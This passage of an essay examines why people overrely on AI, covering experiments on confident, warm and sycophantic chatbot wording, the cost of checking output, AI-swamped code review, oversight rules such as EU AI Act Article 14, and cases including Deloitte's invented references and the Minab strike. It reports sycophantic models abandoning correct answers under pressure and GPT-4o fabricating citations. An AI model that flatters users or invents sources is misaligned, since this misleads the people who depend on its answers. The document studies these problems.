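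Students with the aid did not seem to use the attention they saved for anything else. They were no better than students without it at following the target with the joystick, and they reported the same effort and difficulty. They may have relaxed, which is understandable when the only reward is course credit. That would be harder to excuse in a pilot, although Bainbridge would expect a pilot's attention to drift too.

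## How fluent and confident language increases reliance

The students in Skitka's study could check their automated aid against gauges that were always right. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has nothing to check the answer against, so they have to judge it partly by its wording.

The way a person talks about a subject is useful evidence of how well they know it. A plumber who names the broken part of a boiler, explains why it fails and says how long the repair will take probably knows about boilers, because someone who didn't would struggle to produce so much detail without hesitating. A language model, however, can write just as fluently about a part that doesn't exist.

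The review *Why we believe chatbots* argues that people habitually apply social rules of thumb to computers that behave like humans, and so take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise warn that users may confuse polish with reliability.

The wording of an answer also leaves out much of the model's information about whether the answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that three models gave their own answers with the estimates of people who read the models' explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models gave the right one the higher probability about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The readers did so only about 59 to 60 per cent of the time,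 when guessing would give 50.

### Longer answers

In a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people each judged 40 answers of varying length. Long answers typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

People believed long answers more than short ones, and short ones more than the nine-word ones. The Bayes factors were 25 and over 100, so the results were at least 25 times more likely if length mattered than if it didn't. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave the right answer the higher rating 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the nine-word answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

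This experiment shows an effect on stated trust, not on behaviour. It also tests length better than fluency, since even the nine-word answers were grammatical. Longer answers also contain more reasons, and good reasons would deserve more belief. Citations may have a similar effect. They seem to have had one on the dermatology physicians who gave up right answers when a passage appeared to support CORA's wrong answer.

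### Confident answers

The best-known experiment on confident wording is *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which asked 25 people about capital cities that few people know, such as Palau's. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90 per cent of the time when the opening was confident, and chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time when it was hedged. Plain openings such as "The answer is" had much the same effect as confident ones, with participants relying on the AI nearly 90 per cent of the time.

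Wording probably has a smaller effect in ordinary use than these percentages suggest, because participants had no other information to judge by. The choice was also partly hypothetical, since nobody had to look anything up.

In a follow-up, new groups of 25 people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and chose each time whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. After each round they learned whether they had chosen well. When the AI sounded confident only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, people made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. Confident wording therefore helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if the AI uses it only for the right ones.

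Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 and relied on 73 per cent of them. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but the scoring suggests that relying on confident answers was a good strategy. Ten of the 15 confident answers in those rounds were right, so a person who relied on all 15 would have gained five points, while one who looked up all 15 would have gained none.

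Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar task with 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, who answered half the questions in English. Their reliance on confident openings varied considerably:

| Language | Confident openings that people relied on | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% |
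| French | 55% | 16% |
| German | 62% | 15% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% |

The English figure is well below the 90 per cent from 2024, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the participants and the phrases. In Japanese, GPT-4o hedged most of its answers when asked to say how certain it was, following the norms of the language. But the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because a hedge that comes with most answers gives little reason to doubt any one of them.

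Hedges that stand out make people less likely to accept a statement, even when the statement is correct. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to exactly the statements that were wrong cut acceptance of them from 59 to 34 per cent. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty instead, some were attached to correct statements, and acceptance of those statements fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

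Chatbots sound confident partly because people dislike hedging. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, often using a *reward model*, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Zhou and colleagues gave one such program answers with different openings. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The people whose ratings trained the program did not prefer confident wording to plain wording, but they were biased against hedges. Training on these ratings therefore encourages plain statements, which users treat as confident.

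The models in these experiments are old. Newer models are right more often, so it is safer on average to believe their confident sentences.

### Conversation

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust false information. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, each participant submitted one question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

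Participants who got the more conversational style found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions as people can. The conversational style made participants less inclined to think this way, which gave them less reason to be sceptical. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the experiment assigned conversational styles at random but could not assign beliefs about machines.

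Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether conversation makes people believe all claims more or makes them worse at spotting falsehoods. It also measured credibility ratings rather than behavior, and someone who rates a claim about ginger as fairly credible would not necessarily refuse chemotherapy.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compared how credible people found the same true and false texts in each of those three formats. On average, they found the texts no more credible as a chatbot conversation than as an online article. But they found the false texts more credible as a chatbot conversation, so that format seems to have narrowed the credibility gap between true and false texts. The discussion forum had a similar effect on the false texts and got the highest ratings overall, which suggests that the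 cause may be conversation in general rather than conversation with a machine.

People may find information more credible when it is presented as a conversation, even if they don't take part. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* found this effect in participants who only watched or listened to someone else's supposed exchange. People who do take part can become much more confident without becoming more accurate. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, confidence on questions that participants had been unsure about rose from 21 to 76 per cent after conversations that typically took about a minute, but only 47 per cent of their final answers were right. Those conversations contained arguments as well as a friendly exchange, so the increase can't be attributed to manner alone.

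### Warmth

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured what people did as well as what they believed. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each person got three correct answers and three wrong ones. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The rest had a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer of further help. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

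Participants had roughly double the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm rather than neutral (p = 0.03). Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's mistake would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the same mistake from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance by nudging people towards the chatbot when sources conflict.

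Yazan and colleagues emphasise warmth's effect on agreement with wrong answers because its effect on agreement with right answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size, with the odds of agreeing with a right answer rising by a factor of about 1.9, so the results don't suggest that warmth makes people especially vulnerable to mistakes. The results fit better with a modest increase in agreement with both right and wrong answers. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when they analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

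A cue that makes people accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong, can do good or harm depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose a warm manner leads someone to accept ten more answers out of every hundred. About nine of those ten will be right if the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, but only about five if it is right half the time. In the second case the gains and losses are equal, which would explain why warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy in this experiment.

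The supposedly neutral chatbot was also fairly warm. On a seven-point scale of warmth, participants rated it 4.78 and the warm one 5.66. Comparing the warm chatbot with a colder one might have shown a larger effect. Seven participants mentioned the warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them saw it as a drawback. One of the four complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

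Yazan and colleagues rewrote the neutral answers without changing their content. Outside an experiment, a warmer model may also be less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that training a model to be warm can cause errors, so a friendly chatbot could make more mistakes and also encourage people more strongly to accept them.

### Agreement with the user

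*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with what they already think. A knowledgeable friend's agreement is a good reason to be more confident if the friend reached the same conclusion independently, but not if they would have agreed with whatever you said.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no such instructions. They first tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. They then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions:

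| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | Discussions after which they were less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the baseline, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. But they did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already rather sycophantic. On one test, the baseline's answers matched the user's stated view 72 per cent of the time, while a neutral model's would average 50 per cent.

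An earlier paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that people trusted a model's competence 6 to 8 per cent more when it was sycophantic. The two results are compatible because both show a gap between an assistant that flatters and one that doesn't. Naveed and Fain add that flattering people more than an ordinary chatbot does may not increase trust further.

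The effect on trust did not extend to behavior. The four groups changed their opinions about equally often. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good. Neither task tested overreliance, though, because there was no wrong answer about plastics for people to accept and the emails were easy to write. Naveed and Fain cite a more direct test by Bo and colleagues, in which sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

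Sycophancy also undermines one of the easiest ways to check a chatbot's answer, which is to express doubt and see whether the answer changes. The baseline model often changed its answer when a simulated user wrongly disagreed, so a real user could have learned little from such a change about who was right.

### Cues that come together

Most of these experiments changed more than one thing. The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* praised the question and added greetings that made its answers longer, so some of the effect of warmth could come from flattery or length. Naveed and Fain say they did not separate agreement from tone, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement.

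Steyvers and colleagues come closest to separating the cues because they varied length and certainty independently. A similar experiment could combine a warm or cool tone with agreement or disagreement, using both right and wrong answers of equal length. It would also need to record what people did, since the evidence here on length, conversation and sycophancy is mostly ratings. Even then, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, people outside the laboratory encounter all these cues together.

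### People who check whatever the style

Some people pay little attention to style when deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer. Of the 199 participants in *The Decision to Verify*, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer had a detectable effect on whether people checked.

The best predictor was how much a person trusted chatbots in general. Those who trusted them more were much less likely to open an ordinary website, and more likely to ask the chatbot that had given the answer further questions. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task, when participants had already seen three wrong answers. People who checked would have found more of the errors, which could have lowered their trust. One participant said the chatbots "were mostly wrong, I don't think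 AI or chatbots are trustworthy", which sounds at least partly like a conclusion from the experiment. Trust probably affects checking, but the study can't show how much of the relationship comes from checking affecting trust.

Opening more ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate, either. That result may not apply to most questions, because Yazan and colleagues chose ones on which online sources conflict. For example, they asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites wrongly say the elephants were first. A participant who doubted the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" and looked it up could easily have found a page that agreed with it.

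## When checking an answer costs more than it seems worth

Looking up the mirror question took time, and participants who did so could still end up with the wrong animal. Most checks work better than that, but they all take time or effort, so skipping one can be a reasonable choice. Checking an answer pays when

error rate × chance the check finds the error × loss to the checker > cost of checking

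Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to sort expenses into tax categories. A wrong category costs her $200. Looking up the tax rule finds 80 per cent of errors and takes $5 worth of her time. If 5 per cent of the AI's answers are wrong, each check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 on average, so she should check. If only 1 per cent are wrong, a check saves her $1.60, so she shouldn't.

If her client bears $180 of the loss and she bears only $20, then with 5 per cent errors a check is worth 80 cents to her, so she skips it. But it is still worth $8 to the two of them together, $3 more than it costs. She would have no selfish reason to check until about 31 per cent of the answers were wrong.

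The bookkeeper relies on the AI too much if we count her client's losses, even though she has no mistaken belief about it. She may know its error rate exactly, and then a warning about errors would not change what she does. Bundy and Smith blamed overreliance on people thinking too highly of machines, but people can also rely too much on a machine they judge accurately.

The effort of checking an answer also depends on who does it. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that patchy internet connections, paywalls and expensive mobile data make checking harder for some people. And when many people read the same document, each of them has to repeat the check, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes about scientific papers. It would take less work overall for the author to check once, but the author may lose little if a figure is wrong.

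### How a better system can end the checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this choice, in which a worker can do a task herself, hand it to AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the model, a worker who finds an error still has to redo the task, which takes time and may not succeed. If redoing an entry costs the bookkeeper $30 and she gets it right 75 per cent of the time, finding an error is worth 0.75 × $200 − $30 = $120 to her. If 5 per cent of entries are wrong, a check is worth $4.80, slightly less than it costs.

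They show that a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly change which option is best for her. Under the simpler rule, if the bookkeeper bears the whole $200 loss, she checks when the AI's error rate is 3.2 per cent, and only 0.64 per cent of entries end up wrong. If the error rate falls to 3 per cent, checking no longer pays, so she stops, and 3 per cent of entries end up wrong, nearly five times as many.

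She is still slightly better off, because errors now cost her $6 per entry, compared with $6.28 for errors and checks together before. But if each error also costs her client $200, the total cost to both of them rises from $7.56 per entry to $12. So an improvement in AI can do harm even when everyone responds to it sensibly, if enough of the loss falls on someone other than the person deciding whether to check.

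### An experiment with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking an AI's answer. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

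When the AI only suggested an exit, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path on the maze made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which took the most work to solve unaided. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because the directions also took effort to follow. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

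Those results don't fully separate the effort a check takes from its chance of success. Someone who accepts a wrong exit in a large maze may have skipped the check, or may have tried and got lost. The fourth study avoids this problem by changing the pay instead. Each of the 114 participants earned one cent per correct answer in half of the mazes and 50 cents in the other half, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. The mazes were equally hard and the AI was equally reliable, so people most likely put more effort into checking.

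People were also willing to pay for easier checks. In the last study, they gave up about 19 more of the 100 available credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of human thinking, which is probably too strong as a general account. Participants in studies by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues also became more careful when they were playing for money, but they still accepted many wrong answers. Skitka's students could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, which took almost no effort. The mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used were also unusual because a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, while most chatbot explanations don't show whether the answer is right or wrong.

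### What happened to code review

Software companies keep unusually good records of how work is checked. A developer proposes a change to a program in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes into the product. AI has made these changes much easier to write, but somebody still has to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed changes per engineer. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes up to April 2026. The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

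| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many changes went in without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many others without comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but the pattern is what one would expect from people with a fixed amount of time for careful reading and more and more work to review.

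Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. Perhaps many of the lost reviews weren't worth the effort, or the automated reviews replaced them well enough. He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects and gives little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain.

Each change may also take longer to review when AI wrote it. Among changes by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for size. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects and found that reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether AI-written changes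 take more effort to review, and that their results depend on which AI agents and projects they include. The growth in volume is the better-established cause of the pressure on reviewers.

When an author saves time, the reviewer often has to spend it instead. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and testing that an author leaves undone. An author who submits AI-written code without understanding it saves an hour that the reviewer then spends working out what the code is for.

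### Developers who know the risks

Unchecked reliance on AI doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance of its failures. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none.

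Knowing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also tire of approving things, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample also wasn't representative. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people skip checks only because they don't know about the risks.

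Time is a more plausible reason. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. A survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, is consistent with this. Okuneva, who works there, reports that 96 per cent of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 per cent always verify it before adding it to a project. The words "not fully" and "always" exaggerate the contrast, since a developer who checks only the risky parts may be following the rule perfectly.

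Sometimes checking an AI's answer properly takes as much work as doing the task. The AI then saves time only if nobody checks its answer, and anyone who needs a reliable answer may as well do the work alone. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38 per cent said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself.

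The time needed for checking can also be hard to plan. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, points out that people generally know when they have finished making something, but not when they have checked enough. They don't know whether there is an error to find. The bookkeeper's $5 check has a clear end, but someone checking a 30-page market analysis could go on for days.

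### Time saved and time spent correcting

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes a global survey in which 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The same person could do both, checking a contract but not a lunch invitation. Neither figure shows whether the checks people skip are the ones that aren't worth doing.

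Checking and correcting AI output takes up nearly 40 per cent of the time that AI saves, according to Workday (2026), a company that sells workplace software. Quartz reports that Workday surveyed 3,200 employees, 85 per cent of whom said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. At that rate, a person who saves five hours spends almost two of them fixing the output.

The claim in Wilkins' headline, that errors erase any productivity gains, goes well beyond this evidence. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said they used AI at least monthly and that it saved them an hour or more a week. But the 9 per cent of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

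Self-reported savings can also leave out the time colleagues lose. In *The Workslop Crisis*, Scott cites research by BetterUp and Stanford in which about 40 per cent of American workers had encountered "workslop", AI-generated work that looks professional but has little substance. Each instance took a colleague about two hours to redo. A sender who saved one hour by not checking could truthfully report a gain, even though the sender and the colleague together lost about an hour.

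### Cheaper checks

If the bookkeeper has 1,000 entries and doesn't know the error rate, she can reduce these costs by checking 100 at random for $500, instead of all of them for $5,000. If she finds four errors, the true rate is probably around 5 per cent, because she misses a fifth of the errors in entries she checks, and it makes sense to check the rest. If she finds none, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7 per cent, which is above the 3.1 per cent at which checking starts to pay when she bears the full loss. Random samples are therefore better for showing that a system is unreliable than for showing that it is reliable enough to leave unchecked.

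Checking a targeted sample can do better. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, so checking them all would cost $5,000 and save only $1,600. If the bookkeeper can pick out 100 entries that contain eight of the ten errors, checking those costs $500 and saves $1,280. Knowing which entries to pick is difficult, especially since people's sense of what is hard is a poor guide to where AI fails. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) tests a version of this approach, in which a small model's confidence determines which questions go to a larger one. Using the larger model to verify answers gave good value on easier questions, but little or none on medical ones.

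Automated tests change the calculation more, because running one costs almost nothing. Suppose a test costs five cents and finds only half the errors. Even if the error rate is 1 per cent and the bookkeeper bears just $20 of the loss, the test is worth ten cents to her, so she would run it out of self-interest. For software, Fahn and Li recommend that teams define what counts as correct in advance, through specifications and tests, instead of reading every line. They accept that work involving a lot of judgment can't be specified this way.

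AI can review code too, but the evidence that this saves people work is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) links some ways of involving AI agents to shorter delays. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational company, developers who used AI review did not report finding it easier to keep up. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that after projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests and 14 per cent more comments on each. This may be partly because contributors submitted more changes once the reviewer was available.

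Tests also find only the errors somebody thought to test for. In *The Verification Problem*, Brown describes having two coding agents rebuild part of a product. Every automated test passed, but Brown went through the product by hand and found that new customers couldn't sign up.

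## Why institutions rely on systems their staff do not trust

A large organisation can keep relying on a system even when hardly anyone there thinks it is any good. The bookkeeper could decide for herself which of the AI's tax categories to check, but in a large organisation the person who processes the cases rarely chose the software or set the deadline, and the mistakes may harm people outside the organisation.

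### How reliance outlasts belief

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags suspicious claims, expecting 40 caseworkers to do the work of 60. It cuts 20 posts in the April budget, so the savings are immediate. The errors take longer to show up, because appeals take a year or more and many wrongly accused claimants never appeal. By the time the agency has a decent estimate of the error rate, the 20 caseworkers have left, and switching the software off would create a backlog that the remaining staff could not clear. The agency would therefore keep using the software even if everyone from the director down considered the purchase a mistake.

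Some organisations never measure the errors. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm in war. Lewis thinks the biggest risk of military AI lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because an armed force that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools are helping.

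Quotas can force staff to rely on a system they distrust. Suppose a caseworker thinks half the software's flags are nonsense but has to clear 60 of them by Friday. If a proper investigation takes two hours and accepting a flag without one takes five minutes, she can investigate 18 in a 40-hour week and has to accept the other 42. Her doubts may help her choose the right 18, but she has no time to investigate more. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has seen the same problem in practice. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

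The agency can also make the software's answer the default, so that staff have to justify departing from it but not following it. Suppose managers are lenient with a caseworker who follows a wrong flag, because they blame the software, but discipline one who dismisses a correct flag. If the penalty for the second mistake is ten times as severe, she is better off dismissing a flag only if she is more than 91 per cent sure that it is wrong. The time she needs to write the justification raises that threshold further. Her record will then show her agreeing with the software nearly every time, and her managers may take this as evidence that it works.

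Asking for reasons can discourage staff from overriding good advice on a hunch, which people often do. But an agency that wanted her honest opinion could ask for a sentence of explanation whichever way she decided.

### The human who absorbs the blame

When the caseworker signs the decision, she also takes responsibility for it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame when the whole system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the human closest to it. EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry, notes in its summary of the idea that this can happen without anyone planning it.

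Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots. The autopilot and other software control almost everything a modern aircraft does for most of a flight, but American regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout.

That rule is easier to defend for pilots than for the caseworker. Pilots have years of training and can take the controls, so holding them responsible gives them a good reason to stay alert. The caseworker also has a reason to be careful if she will be blamed, but she has time to check at most 18 flags a week. Her signature also reduces what her managers stand to lose by relying on the software. They decide how much time there is for checking but leave someone else to bear part of the loss, as the bookkeeper does with her client.

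### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people do this badly. A ban on fully automated decisions may therefore do little more than add an official who rubber-stamps them.

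Green's more original claim is that these rules can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose critics tell the benefits agency that its software is wrong half the time. The agency can answer that the software only advises and that a trained caseworker makes every decision. If a scandal follows, it can point out that a caseworker approved the case. The rule has then helped the agency keep the software and shift blame to frontline staff.

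He would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. It would then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

Defenders of oversight can cite a case that Green himself discusses. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline use an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. When a fault produced wrong scores, the staff overrode many of them. They had other information about the families and the authority to disagree with the scores.

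Even poor oversight can also be worth having. The dermatology physicians and Skitka's students missed many errors but still caught others. In Bundy's examples of false missile warnings, one person's doubt mattered more than any number of routine approvals. Green isn't proposing to remove the human, which would usually leave a bad system with nobody to stop it.

These replies do more to weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms than the claim about legitimacy. An overseer who catches a third of the errors is useful, but her presence is a poor reason to buy software that makes thousands of them. But a survey of policies can't show that an oversight rule ever led an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. Agencies have many other reasons to adopt bad systems, such as saving the 20 salaries.

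### What Article 14 requires

The best-known oversight rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which Green discusses as a draft. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it.

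Unusually for a law, Article 14 names automation bias. Overseers must be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness helps people a little in catching wrong recommendations, but not in noticing missing ones. It would help the caseworker less, because the caseworker already knows the software is poor and lacks the time to act on that knowledge. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, but Article 26 requires organisations to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court might decide that support includes enough time.

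Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's study, adding a second person made no significant difference, but the pairs watched the same display together. Two people who each examine the match without knowing the other's verdict may well do better.

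The EU planned to apply these rules from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to tell whether Article 14 reduces overreliance.

Article 14 also covers less than its reputation suggests. It would not have applied to either of the next two cases even if they had happened in Europe, because the Act exempts military systems and does not list drafting a consultant's report as a high-risk use.

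### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or don't meet other obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written. He found up to 20 errors, including academic papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

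Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department published a corrected version of the review that October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

The evidence of overreliance is strong, although Deloitte did not publicly blame the errors on AI. People misquote books and get page numbers wrong, but they seldom invent a book and attribute it to a real professor, as language models readily do. Somebody then let the references into the final report without looking them up. The original had about 140, so one person spending five minutes on each could have checked them all in about 12 hours, which is little time for a report at this price.

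Failing to check the references was also ordinary negligence. A consulting firm should verify the references in a draft whether a graduate trainee or a language model wrote it, and doing so required no special knowledge of AI. The model probably made the errors, and the firm's quality control failed to catch them.

Nothing public shows what the consultants thought of GPT-4o. They may have trusted it, or they may have known that it invents references but run out of time to check them. Deloitte would have kept any savings from skipping the check, while the department, and potentially the people facing penalties, bore most of the risk. Deloitte took on some of the loss through the refund, but only because an outsider happened to know what his colleague had written.

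The department was in a different position because it was relying on Deloitte, and it is normally reasonable to trust a reputable firm without checking every footnote.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

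American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture and generated options for attacking each target. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

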